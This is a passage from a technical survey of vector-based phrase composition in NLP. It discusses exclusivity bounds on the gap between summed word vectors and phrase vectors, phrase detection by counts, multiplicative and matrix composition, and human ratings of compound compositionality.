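They assume that A and B are unrelated, so A·B is zero, and that A and B each overlap with P by zero or more, since each shares a word with the phrase. The middle term can then only reduce the error. Dropping it gives the bound:

distance ≤ √((*a*² + *b*² + *ab*)/2)

If only a tenth of each word's occurrences fall outside the phrase, *a* = *b* = 0.1 and the distance is at most 0.12. If 99% fall outside it, the bound is 1.21, which is hardly a limit, because the average of two vectors unrelated to the phrase would be 1.22 away and even the zero vector is only 1 away. When *a* and *b* are equal, the bound is below 1 only if each word has at least 18% of its occurrences in the phrase, and few ordinary phrases come near that. The bound is much lower if one word occurs only in the phrase. It is then 0.71 even when the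 other word almost never occurs there.

The same assumptions limit the cosine gap. The gap is largest when neither A nor B overlaps with P, and it is then

1 − (2 − *a* − *b*) / √(*a*² + *b*² + (2 − *a* − *b*)²)

For *a* = *b* = 0.9, the gap is 0.84. If the other uses of each word resemble the phrase, so that A·P and B·P are both 0.5, the gap is only 0.23, even though the exclusivity is the same.

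The term that Tian and colleagues drop is therefore the one that depends on meaning. The other uses of "tax" and "rate" have a lot in common with "tax rate", while the other uses of "red" and "tape" have little in common with "red tape". The bound does not reflect this difference. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether distinguishing compositional phrases such as "high price" from non-compositional ones such as "white lie" could improve the theory.

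### The assumptions and the test

The theorem concerns a randomly chosen phrase in an infinitely large corpus, and it rests on several assumptions about text:

- Word frequencies follow Zipf's law.
- Near a random word or phrase, the chance that a context word is at least *x* times as common as usual is proportional to 1/*x*, for large enough *x*.
- The probabilities of different context words vary independently.
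- The other uses of the two words have independent contexts, and the other uses of each word overlap positively with the phrase.

F must also grow more slowly than the square root. The second assumption makes extreme ratios fairly common, so if F grew faster, a few huge values would dominate the vectors and their lengths would not converge to 1.

Tian and colleagues tested these assumptions on the British National Corpus, using the 16,210 words and 45,398 unordered word pairs that each occurred more than 200 times. The independence assumptions held only roughly. For 90% of pairs of context words, the correlation across phrases was between 0.05 and 0.15, which is weak, but with so many phrases even a correlation of 0.012 would be enough to reject strict independence. For most context words, the contexts of the two words' other uses had a slight negative correlation, typically about −0.2, which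 reduces the error and so doesn't invalidate the bound. The 1/*x* pattern held well on average, but only 16% of individual context words passed a statistical test for it, even with a lenient threshold.

The conclusions held up better than the assumptions. With the logarithm, most phrase vectors had lengths between 0.9 and 1.1. The researchers then plotted each phrase's actual distance against its bound. With the logarithm or the square root the distances stayed within the bound, and with raw probabilities they did not. (The square root is just outside the theorem's condition, but extreme ratios are slightly rarer in real text than the theory assumes, which leaves some room.)

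Tian and colleagues call the bound "remarkably tight". If the actual distances are close to the bound, the overlaps that the proof drops must be small for most phrases, including transparent ones. That is plausible for vectors with 16,210 numbers, most of them about rare words that seldom occur near any given target. But if the overlaps are that small, exclusivity accounts for much more of the distance between these vectors than meaning does.

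### Skip-gram fits the bound less well

Word vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions, so Tian and colleagues repeated the test after reducing the vectors to 200 dimensions in several ways. One was singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the 200-dimensional vectors that reproduce the full table with the smallest squared error. Distances between SVD vectors still mostly stayed within the bound, but those between skip-gram vectors and between GloVe vectors did not.

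They had predicted this from the training objectives. SVD weights every entry in the table equally, while skip-gram and GloVe give less weight to rare contexts, which the proof mainly depends on. Skip-gram also penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. So for skip-gram, the bound is a reason to expect smaller gaps for exclusive phrases, but it guarantees nothing about any particular phrase.

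The mixture step itself seems to carry over to skip-gram. It is essentially the OR formula of Naito and colleagues, with the uses of "tape" inside and outside the phrase as its two meanings. That formula worked almost perfectly for their invented words but less well for real ambiguous words, whose meanings they had to represent by other words. For 22 hand-made examples, most of them words with unrelated meanings, the average cosine between skip-gram's vector and the formula's prediction was 0.44, against 0.27 for randomly chosen words. The two halves of a phrase's contexts need no stand-in words, so the results for invented words are probably the better guide to how well the formula works for phrases.

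### "Hong Kong" and "hot dog"

The bound depends only on counts, so a name or fixed expression whose words rarely occur apart should have a small gap, however opaque it is. For example, the gap for "Hong Kong" should be small, even though few English speakers could work out what the name means from "Hong" and "Kong".

The first three rows of this table use counts from the first 50 million words of an October 2015 copy of Wikipedia, where "Hong" occurs 2,438 times, "Kong" 2,694 times and the pair 2,205 times. The last row uses the invented figures for "red tape".

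| Phrase | *a* | *b* | Bound on the distance | Largest cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Los Angeles | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| red tape | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 0.99 |

This contradicts the common claim that adding word vectors works poorly for conventional phrases as a class. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a recent version of this claim in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, listing "hot dog", phrasal verbs such as "give up" and sarcastic remarks among the expressions that addition alone cannot capture accurately. Their experiments don't test this on two-word phrases. They use sentences, film ratings and single words, for example predicting the vector of a word with several suffixes from vectors for its root and each suffix.

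Opaque meaning may well be why addition fails for "hot dog". But "hot" and "dog" also occur mostly apart, so a large gap could come from low exclusivity instead. "Hocus pocus" is a better test because it is as opaque as "hot dog", but its words hardly ever occur apart. If opacity were enough to cause a large gap, "hocus pocus" would have one, but on Tian and colleagues' account it should not.

The prediction holds only if each occurrence of the phrase also counts as an occurrence of its words. After merging, the vectors for "Hong" and "Kong" come only from their remaining uses, such as people called Hong and films about King Kong. This is equivalent to setting *a* and *b* to 1, which makes the bound 1.22 for every phrase. "Hong Kong" could easily have a large gap with merging and almost none without it. After merging, a word that never occurs outside the phrase would have no vector.

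### Twice the vector

Allen and Hospedales correctly conclude that a sum lies close to a paraphrase's vector when the words are "materially independent". Measured by cosine, a sum can also work well for words like "Hong" and "Kong", which are about as dependent as two words can be. When two words occur only in the phrase, the dependence error is as large as the phrase's PMI, but it only makes the sum twice as long as the phrase vector, so the cosine gap is zero. The shift of −log *k* in skip-gram doesn't change this, because each word's ideal vector is still identical to the phrase's.

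More generally, an error that is a multiple of the phrase vector does not change the cosine. The gap is therefore zero for independent words, whose error is zero, and for fully exclusive words, whose error is minus one times the phrase vector. "Red tape" fits neither case. In the invented figures, its error is 0.35 times the phrase's PMI near "bureaucracy" and −4.9 times near "scissors", so the sum points in a different direction from the phrase vector.

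Tian and colleagues study the straight-line distance between the phrase vector and the average of the two word vectors. For exclusive words, this distance and the cosine gap are both zero. Where the sum is exact, the cosine gap is still zero, but the distance is 0.5 because the average is half as long as the phrase vector. A low bound therefore implies a small cosine gap, but a phrase with a high bound can also have a small gap.

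In practice, even "Hong Kong" should have a small gap left over, because "Kong" is a context of "Hong" almost every time "Hong" occurs but is not a context of the phrase. Skip-gram therefore has to fit that very strong association in the vector for "Hong" but not in the vector for "Hong_Kong".

### Comparison with human judgements

Tian and colleagues also tested whether averaged vectors reflect human judgments of which phrases are similar. They used an existing dataset in which 18 people rated the similarity of pairs of phrases from 1 to 7. One rater gave "vast amount" and "large quantity" a 7, and "hear word" and "remember name" a 1. The dataset has 108 pairs each of verb–object phrases, compound nouns and adjective–noun phrases. The score is Spearman's correlation between the human ratings and the cosine similarities of the averaged vectors. It is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order.

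| Vectors | Verb–object | Compound noun | Adjective–noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| SVD, logarithm | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| SVD, square root | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SVD, raw probabilities | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Human upper bound | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The upper bound is below 1 because the raters disagreed. Adding skip-gram vectors reaches 62% to 72% of it, which is respectable for a method that ignores grammar and has nothing to tune. The skip-gram scores might have been higher with the usual settings, since Tian and colleagues used only two noise words and no subsampling to keep the methods comparable. Addition has remained competitive in later models. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), it came close to the best method, ridge regression, which is a fitted linear model.

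These scores are weak evidence about the gap between composed and observed vectors, because both vectors in each comparison are composed. Many of the phrases are too rare in the corpus to have observed vectors. Skip-gram has the best score for adjective–noun phrases, although its vectors violate the bound. Raw probabilities gave a smaller average distance between the average of the word vectors and the phrase vector than the logarithm or the square root did, but they agree least with people on compound nouns and adjective–noun phrases. So a method with a small average distance doesn't necessarily represent meaning well.

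### Making addition sensitive to word order

The bound described above, like the sum itself, is the same for "horse race" and "race horse". Tian and colleagues made plain averaging account for word order. Since averaging strengthens the contexts that two words share, they changed the contexts so that the words share them only when they occur in the right order.

Each word gets two vectors, one for when it is the left-hand word of a phrase and one for when it is the right-hand word. Context words get a label, "near" for the closest two on each side and "far" for the next two. The left-hand word skips the word immediately to its right, and the right-hand word skips the word immediately to its left. In "of your income, your tax rate is generally less than", both "tax" and "rate" then have the same labelled contexts:

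- near: "income", "your", "is", "generally"
- far: "of", "your", "less", "than"

The phrase "tax rate" also has these contexts. If the text had "rate tax" instead, the left-hand vector for "tax" and the right-hand vector for "rate" would skip the wrong words. Many contexts near one word would be far from the other, and the vectors would share much less.

The same bound applies to these vectors, with *a* and *b* counting only occurrences in the right order. In the British National Corpus, the distances stayed within the bound, but they could exceed it when the researchers compared each average with the vector for the reversed phrase. The nearest word pairs also changed with the order. "Pose problem" was close to "arise dilemma" and "tackle difficulty", while "problem pose" was close to "difficulty cause" and "dilemma cause". The nearest pairs were not always close in meaning. For example,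 the neighbours of "high price" included "low rate" and "low cost".

On the phrase-similarity test, the new contexts improved the square-root SVD vectors only slightly, to 0.44, 0.52 and 0.49. When the vectors used the logarithm instead, the new contexts made all three scores slightly worse. Tian and colleagues suggest that splitting the contexts into near and far leaves fewer examples of each, which hurts the logarithm more because it gives more weight to rare contexts.

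## The view that idioms need vectors of their own

The third view is based on meaning, which the bound of Tian and colleagues does not account for. Someone who knows the words "top", "dog" and "day" but has never met "top dog" or "dog days" would struggle to guess that the first means the person in charge and the second a period of inactivity. Baldwin and Kim (2010), in *Multiword Expressions*, therefore argue that speakers must store such phrases as units. They cite estimates that the number of phrases a speaker stores is of the same order of magnitude as the number of single words. If vectors for idioms must also be stored as units, no rule that uses only the vectors for "red" and "tape" can produce the meaning "bureaucracy", and "red tape" needs a vector learned from the sentences in which it occurs.

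Mikolov and colleagues, whose paper popularised adding word vectors, also take this view. They call the inability to represent idiomatic phrases an inherent limitation of word vectors. Besides "Air Canada", they give the example of "Boston Globe", which is a newspaper and so not a natural combination of the meanings of "Boston" and "Globe".

### Finding phrases by counting

Giving every sequence of words its own token would take too much memory, so Mikolov and colleagues scored each pair of adjacent words:

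score(*w*₁, *w*₂) = [count(*w*₁ *w*₂) − δ] / [count(*w*₁) × count(*w*₂)]

Pairs that score above a chosen threshold become single tokens. The discount δ stops the program from forming too many phrases out of very rare words. Without the discount, multiplying the score by the length of the text gives the ratio of the pair's actual to expected occurrences, whose logarithm is the PMI. The score therefore ranks pairs by PMI, with a penalty for rare pairs.

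This table assumes a text of 50 million words and a discount of 5. The counts for "Hong Kong" are the Wikipedia counts given earlier, and the others are invented.

| Pair | Count of first word | Count of second word | Count of pair | Score × 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2,438 | 2,694 | 2,205 | 16,700 |
| swimming pool | 3,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 2,200 |
| red tape | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 9 |
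| this is | 200,000 | 500,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
| two misspellings side by side | 1 | 1 | 1 | −200 million |

Without the discount, the two misspellings would score 50 million and top the list.

A threshold of 100 would merge "Hong Kong" and "swimming pool" but leave "red tape" as two words. A threshold of 5 would also merge "red tape", along with any ordinary pair more than about five times as common as chance predicts. The formula favours words that often occur together and seldom apart, unlike an idiom made of two common words. The phrases it favours have high exclusivity, so the average of their word vectors should already be close to the phrase vector if the phrase's occurrences still count towards its words.

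Mikolov and colleagues usually ran the program over the text two to four times, lowering the threshold each time. One pass can join "New" and "York", and a later pass can join "New_York" and "Times".

To test the vectors, they wrote 3,218 analogies about newspapers, ice hockey teams, basketball teams, airlines and company executives. In one, the model has to find the phrase that relates to Cincinnati as "Baltimore Sun" relates to Baltimore, which is "Cincinnati Enquirer". The best model with 300 dimensions, trained on about a billion words of news, got 47% right. A model with 1,000 dimensions, which used the whole sentence as context, got 66% right after training on 6 billion words and 72% after about 33 billion.

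These results show that phrase tokens can get good vectors when there is a lot of text. We can learn little about idioms from them, because nearly all the phrases are names and Mikolov and colleagues did not test how well sums of word vectors would do. The smaller models also did poorly on rare phrases. In one, the nearest neighbour of "Alan Bean", an astronaut who walked on the Moon, was "Rebbeca Naomi".

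### Idiomatic in meaning or only in frequency

Linguists have a distinction that explains why the formula can miss "red tape". Baldwin and Kim, who take their definitions from a 2002 paper by Ivan Sag and colleagues, list several ways in which a phrase can be idiomatic. Two matter here:

- Semantic idiomaticity means that the meaning does not follow from the parts, as when "middle of the road" refers to political moderation.
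- Statistical idiomaticity means that the words occur together much more often than their separate frequencies, or the frequencies of alternative wordings, would suggest. English speakers say "many thanks" but not "several thanks", and "salt and pepper" more often than "pepper and salt".

The phrase-finding score measures only the statistical kind.

Cordeiro, Ramisch and Villavicencio, in *mwetoolkit+sem*, provide evidence that collocations and idioms are distinct. They used 1,042 English noun compounds that four people had judged separately for conventionality and for non-compositionality. Log-likelihood, an association measure based only on frequencies, like the phrase-finding score, had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the judgements of conventionality and −0.19 with those of non-compositionality. It therefore helped identify collocations but not idioms.

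Semantic idiomaticity is harder to define. Sag and colleagues considered "traffic light" idiomatic only in the statistical sense. Baldwin and Kim also count it as semantically idiomatic, because the two words could equally describe a device for lighting the way of traffic. They include "bus driver" too, since nothing in the words rules out someone who drives like a bus. By that standard most compound nouns are idioms, but there is little reason to expect a large cosine gap for "bus driver", because its neighbours, such as "route" and "passengers", are likely near "bus" as well.

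### Four kinds of phrase

The three views differ most clearly when we group phrases by what makes them unusual. The exclusivity column in this table gives an upper limit, not a prediction.

| Kind of phrase | If the sum combines contexts | Largest gap that exclusivity allows | If idioms need their own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque idiom ("red tape") | Large | Large | Large |
| One idiomatic word ("spelling bee", "snail mail") | Medium | Large, unless the words seldom occur apart | Medium |
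| Proper name ("Air Canada", "Hong Kong") | Depends on the neighbours | Large for "Air Canada", tiny for "Hong Kong" | Large |
| Fixed but transparent ("swimming pool") | Small | Large | Small |

All three views allow a large gap for "red tape", so it can't decide between them.

"Swimming pool" is a more useful example. In the invented counts, 13% of each word's occurrences fall inside the phrase, so the cosine gap could be as large as 0.79. A small gap would therefore have to come from similarity of meaning.

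The second and third views disagree most about names. Mikolov and colleagues treat names as idioms because nobody could derive a particular company from "air" and "Canada". But a word vector reflects the words that typically appear nearby, and these can be predictable from the parts of a name. "Air Canada" probably occurs near "flights" and "Toronto", which are also likely to occur near "air" and "Canada". So the gap for a name might be small even if its meaning can't be derived from its words.

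When only one word in a phrase is idiomatic, the sum of the word vectors is partly right. In "spelling bee", "spelling" has its usual meaning, while "bee" means a gathering. In "snail mail", only "mail" is literal. For a rough estimate, suppose that the phrase's vector points the same way as the literal word's vector, and that the other word's vector has the same length but is perpendicular to it. The cosine between the sum and the phrase vector is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which leaves a gap of 0.29 from a perfect match.

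### Multiplication and weighted sums

Defenders of composition can reply that idioms only expose the weakness of addition, and that a better rule would cover more phrases. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared several rules on vectors of counts. In their made-up example, the columns stand for the contexts "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey":

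| | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| run | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.4 × horse + 0.6 × run | 0.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Product | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

The product keeps only the contexts that the words share. It also discards "jockey" completely, because "run" has a zero there.

Their test used short sentences with ambiguous verbs. "The fire glowed" should be closer to "the fire burned" than to "the fire beamed", while "the face glowed" should be closer to "the face beamed". Each method was scored by its Spearman correlation with the similarity ratings of 49 people. Addition scored 0.04, weighted addition 0.09, multiplication 0.17, and a mixture of weighted addition and multiplication 0.19. The correlation between individual raters was 0.40. Ignoring the noun scored 0.08, so addition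 captured nothing useful about how the noun changes the verb.

In a later and larger comparison, Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, tested phrases instead of sentences and included a vector learned for the phrase as a unit:

| Method | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Weighted addition | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
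| Multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Phrase's own vector | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On ordinary phrases, the phrase's own vector beat plain addition for adjective-noun pairs but did slightly worse for the other two types, and multiplication beat it on all three. Mitchell and Lapata avoided highly fixed phrases in their materials, and they suggest that stored vectors may suit fixed, frequent phrases better.

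The success of multiplication is compatible with adding skip-gram vectors. Each number in Mitchell and Lapata's vectors is the probability of a context word near the target divided by the context word's overall probability, and the logarithm of that ratio is the PMI. Multiplying two ratios is therefore equivalent to adding two PMIs, which is roughly what adding skip-gram vectors does. "Addition" in their tables means adding the ratios themselves, which acts more like an OR than an AND.

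Multiplying skip-gram vectors number by number would make little sense. Skip-gram's training objective depends only on inner products, which stay the same if we rotate all the target and context vectors together. So no single number in a vector has a fixed meaning, and the rotation would change the number-by-number product.

Weighted sums work with skip-gram vectors, but every weighted sum of two vectors lies in the plane that contains them, so it can't match a phrase vector outside that plane. In the worked example with three numbers per vector, the sum of "red" and "tape" had a cosine of 0.44 with "red_tape". The best weighting puts almost all the weight on "tape" and raises the cosine to only 0.57.

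Fixed weights also help some phrases and hurt others. For noun–noun phrases, Mitchell and Lapata's best weights in 2010 were 0.68 for the first noun and 0.32 for the second. Under the rough assumptions above, those weights shrink the gap for "spelling bee" from 0.29 to 0.10 but widen the gap for "snail mail" to 0.57. Choosing the weights separately for each phrase would solve this, but the program would then have to store something about each phrase.

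Multiplying word vectors can also spot idioms without learning a vector for the phrase. *Detecting Compositionality of Multi-Word Expressions using Nearest Neighbours in Vector Space Models* (Kiela and Clark, 2013) tests verb–object pairs by replacing one word with a similar one and measuring how far the product moves. Over ten replacement verbs, the average distance was 0.457 for "lend money" and only 0.069 for "take breath". Kiela and Clark explain that "take" and "breath" share few contexts outside the idiom, so replacing "take" hardly changes the product. A program could use this test to decide which phrases should get their own tokens, whereas the phrase-finding score uses only counts.

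### Adjectives as matrices

Baroni and Zamparelli proposed a more flexible rule, in which each adjective is a matrix that turns the vector for a noun into the vector for the phrase. Each number in the phrase's vector is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the noun's vector, and the matrix holds the weights. They used matrices because an adjective changes different nouns in different ways. For example, a red Ferrari is red on the outside, a red watermelon on the inside, and a red traffic light only in its signal.

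To learn the matrix for "red", the program takes many nouns that occur with "red" and finds the weights that best turn their vectors into the observed vectors for "red car", "red cover" and so on. Baroni and Zamparelli hoped that one matrix for "green" could capture both its colour sense with concrete nouns such as "chair" and its political sense with abstract nouns such as "initiative", though they did not test this directly.

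They tried the method on 26,440 phrases formed from 36 adjectives, using vectors built from 2.8 billion words of text. For each phrase, they left it out of the training data, predicted its vector, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by closeness to the prediction. The median rank of the phrase's observed vector was 170 for matrices, 257 for addition, 448 for the noun's vector alone, and worse than 1,000 for multiplication.

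So matrices were clearly better than addition, but for 27% of phrases the observed vector still wasn't among the 1,000 nearest to the prediction. The matrix method also needs many examples of every adjective, while addition needs none.

Some of the failures may be due to poor observed vectors. Predicted and observed vectors tended to match less well for rarer phrases (a correlation of −0.48 between frequency and rank). The observed vector for "historical thing" had "different today" as its nearest neighbour, while the predicted vector had "historical reality", which makes more sense. A large gap between the two vectors can therefore mean that a rare phrase's observed vector is unreliable. This is a problem for the view that idioms need their own vectors, because many idioms are rare.

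### Blending the two kinds of vector

Instead of choosing between a composed and a stored vector, a program can use both. This is the approach of Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2016), in *Adaptive Joint Learning of Compositional and Non-Compositional Phrase Embeddings*, who worked with pairs of a verb and its object. Their vector for a phrase *p* is

v(*p*) = α(*p*) c(*p*) + (1 − α(*p*)) n(*p*)

where c(*p*) is a composed vector and n(*p*) is the phrase's own. The composed vector comes from a matrix for the verb, much as in Baroni and Zamparelli's method. The weight α(*p*), between 0 and 1, depends on which verb and object the phrase contains, how frequent the phrase is and how high its PMI is. The program learns the weights together with the vectors, by learning to tell real combinations such as "importer make payment" from altered ones such as "importer eat payment". Nobody tells it which phrases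 are idioms.

The weights were still roughly as one would hope. After training on Wikipedia, α was 0.71 for "buy car", 0.19 for "bear fruit" and 0.07 for "shed light". The nearest neighbours of "take toll" changed from "deplete division" and "necessitate monitoring" with composition alone to "put strain" and "cause strain" with the blend. But "make noise" got a weight of only 0.33, although people rated it fully compositional. The program had learned to give low weights to verbs such as "make" and "take", which occur in many idioms. As a result, the neighbours of "make noise" included "attack intruder", while composition alone gave the much better "make sound".

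Hashimoto and Tsuruoka measured the benefit on 200 pairs of verbs with the same subject and object. "Run" and "operate" mean much the same when people do them to a company, for example, while "run" and "move" do not. The scores are again correlations with human ratings of similarity:

| Training text | Composed only | Fixed half-and-half blend | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.595 |
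| Wikipedia | 0.576 | 0.491 | 0.598 |
| Both | not reported | 0.610 | 0.623 |

Learned weights beat composition alone by about 0.02 on each text. They were much better than the fixed blend on Wikipedia, slightly better on the combined text and no better on the British National Corpus. These gains are small, but the test is about ambiguous verbs, so few of its items depend on idioms.

### Can one rule handle the exceptions?

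One argument for giving idioms their own vectors is that a composition rule can't correctly represent both the literal and the idiomatic use of the same words. "Red tape" can mean bureaucracy or tape that is red. The rule receives the same two vectors in either case and must return the same result, so it is wrong for at least one use.

This is true, but a stored vector has the same defect. Training gives "red_tape" a single vector for all its uses. Baldwin and Kim's example is "Kim made a face", which is idiomatic when the face is made at a policeman and literal in a pottery class. If a phrase is literal half the time and the two uses have unrelated contexts, Naito and colleagues' OR formula puts its vector midway between the vectors for the two uses, with a cosine of about 0.71 to each. Stored vectors work well when one use dominates. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka checked "bear fruit" in the British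 National Corpus and found that most occurrences were idiomatic, so a single low weight suited it. With either kind of vector, a program needs the surrounding words to tell the two uses apart.

A better argument is that a rule that works for unseen phrases has to treat similar words similarly. If the matrix for "red" gave "red tape" its bureaucratic meaning, it would probably give "red ribbon" a similar one, because "tape" and "ribbon" have similar vectors. The two results differ by the matrix multiplied by the difference between the noun vectors, so they are close unless the matrix stretches that difference enormously.

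One reply is that a flexible enough function can memorise idioms as exceptions. A matrix that maps 300 numbers to 300 numbers has 90,000 weights and can match the vectors of any 300 phrases exactly, provided that none of the noun vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Baroni and Zamparelli's data had only 202 nouns for the adjective "mental", so an unrestricted matrix could have reproduced every phrase with "mental", idioms included. They restricted the fit to 50 combinations of the noun's numbers, partly to prevent this kind of overfitting. Larger neural networks can memorise many more exceptions.

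So a function of the two word vectors can produce the vector for "red tape". But the memorising matrix saves no space, because it contains 90,000 numbers, as many as 300 phrase vectors with 300 numbers each. And it can produce the idiom's vector only after training has supplied it, so the information still comes from the phrase's own occurrences. This leaves a weaker version of the idiom view, in which a program has to learn each opaque idiom individually but doesn't have to store the result in a separate vector.

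How much to store also depends on the amount of text. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka expect that with almost unlimited data, α would fall to nearly zero for all phrases, even "buy car", because a phrase's own vector can always fit its contexts at least as well as a composed one. They also argue that storing idioms separately makes the composition rule easier to learn, since idioms are misleading examples of it.

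*Learning Semantic Composition to Detect Non-compositionality of Multiword Expressions* (Yazdani, Farahmand and Henderson, 2015) replaced addition with trained composition functions, including neural networks. Using the gap to detect idioms works only if the function fits ordinary phrases better than idioms, so a function that had memorised "red tape" would fail to detect it.

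## Does the cosine gap match human ratings of compositionality?

If addition fails because of idiomatic meaning, phrases that people find opaque should have larger cosine gaps than phrases they find transparent. Researchers test this by asking people to rate how compositional phrases are, then correlating the ratings with the sum score, which is the cosine between the sum of the word vectors and the observed phrase vector. The gap is one minus the sum score, so its correlation with the ratings has the same size but the opposite sign.

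### Asking people how literal a phrase is

Most later studies use the ratings that Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar (2011) collected for *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns*. They picked 90 English compounds of four kinds: both words literal ("swimming pool"), only the first literal ("night owl"), only the second ("zebra crossing") and neither ("smoking gun"). Paid online raters read five sentences containing a compound, chose the definition that fitted most of them, and scored how literal the phrase was on a scale from 0 to 5. In separate tasks, raters scored each word in the same way. Thirty people did each task, and the researchers threw out 383 of the 8,100 answers.

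| Compound | First word | Second word | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| swimming pool | 4.80 | 4.90 | 4.87 |
| spelling bee | 4.81 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| night owl | 4.47 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| snail mail | 0.60 | 4.59 | 1.31 |
| silver bullet | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A weighted sum of the two word ratings accounts for 94% of the variation in the phrase ratings, while the first word's rating alone accounts for 61% and the second's for 51%. Individual raters disagreed a lot about whole phrases, with an average correlation of 0.52 between them, but averaging over nearly 30 people removes much of that noise.

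In 2016 Carlos Ramisch and colleagues added another 90 English compounds. Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues (2019), an overlapping group, describe the procedure in *Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds*. Participants read three sentences, wrote two or three synonyms and then scored the compound. People who scored first contradicted themselves more often. The list has equal shares of idiomatic, half-idiomatic and transparent compounds, and the average scores run from 0.21 for "wet blanket" to 5.00 for "insurance company".

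Two other collections also have human ratings. The DiSCo phrases, from a 2011 competition for programs that detect idioms, include 144 adjective–noun pairs. People scored these from 0 to 100 after reading four or five sentences. Most are fairly transparent, and they average 68, compared with 53 for each of the two English compound lists on the same scale. The German collection has 246 compounds, such as "Ahornblatt" (maple leaf), scored from 1 to 7.

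### The first test with word2vec

Salehi, Cook and Baldwin (2015) were the first to compare such ratings with word2vec vectors, in *A Word Embedding Approach to Predicting the Compositionality of Multiword Expressions*. They trained on English and German Wikipedia after merging every occurrence of a compound into one token. They then computed two scores for each compound:

- the sum score, cos(phrase, *w*₁ + *w*₂)
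- the word-by-word score, α cos(phrase, *w*₁) + (1 − α) cos(phrase, *w*₂), with α = 0.7 for noun compounds

Besides skip-gram, they used CBOW, the other word2vec model, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The table gives Pearson's correlation with the ratings, which is 1 if the score rises in a straight line with the rating.

| Vectors | Reddy, sum | Reddy, word by word | German, sum | German, word by word |
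|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, 500 dimensions | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Skip-gram, 1,000 dimensions | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| CBOW, 500 dimensions | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CBOW, 1,000 dimensions | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The cosine gap is related to human ratings for English, but much more weakly for German. Salehi and colleagues attribute the German results to a smaller Wikipedia and to their simple text processing, which searched for exact strings and so missed inflected forms. Twenty-five of the 246 German compounds were too rare to get a vector, so they received the average score of the others.

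The English figures look less impressive next to a baseline that used plain counts of about 1,000 context words as vectors. It reached 0.71 on the Reddy compounds, higher than either skip-gram model. Only the largest CBOW model beat it on that list, and barely, so Salehi and colleagues' conclusion that word embeddings beat count vectors fits their German results better than their Reddy results.

The other baseline translated the compound and its two words into other languages and measured how similar the resulting strings were, without using vectors. The French for "olive oil" is "huile d'olive", which contains the French words for both "olive" and "oil", and overlap like this suggests that a phrase is transparent. The translation baseline scored 0.64 on the Reddy compounds, about the same as skip-gram, and 0.37 on the German ones. A correlation of 0.63 is therefore unimpressive for this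 list. But combining the two methods raised the best result to 0.80, so they make different mistakes.

Salehi and colleagues also tried a version of skip-gram that learns two vectors for each word, one per sense, which ought to help with ambiguous words like "tape". They compared all combinations of senses and kept the highest similarity. The sum score was no better than ordinary skip-gram's on the English Reddy compounds (0.59 to 0.63) and much worse on the German ones (0.10 to 0.15). Keeping the highest similarity may be part of the problem, because an idiom then looks transparent if any sense of its words happens to resemble it.

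### The same ratings with other kinds of vector

Four years later two members of the same team repeated the test with newer models. For *How Well Do Embedding Models Capture Non-compositionality*, Nandakumar, Baldwin and Salehi (2019) trained word2vec and FastText on a January 2019 copy of Wikipedia and used ready-made versions of ELMo and BERT, two neural networks that compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. These are the correlations for the sum score:

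| Vectors | Reddy | Ramisch | DiSCo adjective–noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ELMo, words alone | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| ELMo, with sentences | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| BERT, words alone | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BERT, with sentences | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Word2vec scored best on all three lists. FastText's low score on the Reddy compounds can't be due to its training text, because both models were trained on the same Wikipedia text. A likelier cause is that fastText builds the vector for a merged token such as "closeshave" partly from the same character sequences as the vectors for "close" and "shave". ELMo and BERT were trained on different text, so their scores are weaker evidence about the methods themselves. Supplying up to 25 example sentences per phrase helped them only slightly. Later contextual models need a separate comparison.

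The team also tested vectors for whole passages of text. Correlations were 0.32 to 0.41 for InferSent, a sentence encoder, and zero or below for doc2vec, an extension of word2vec to documents.

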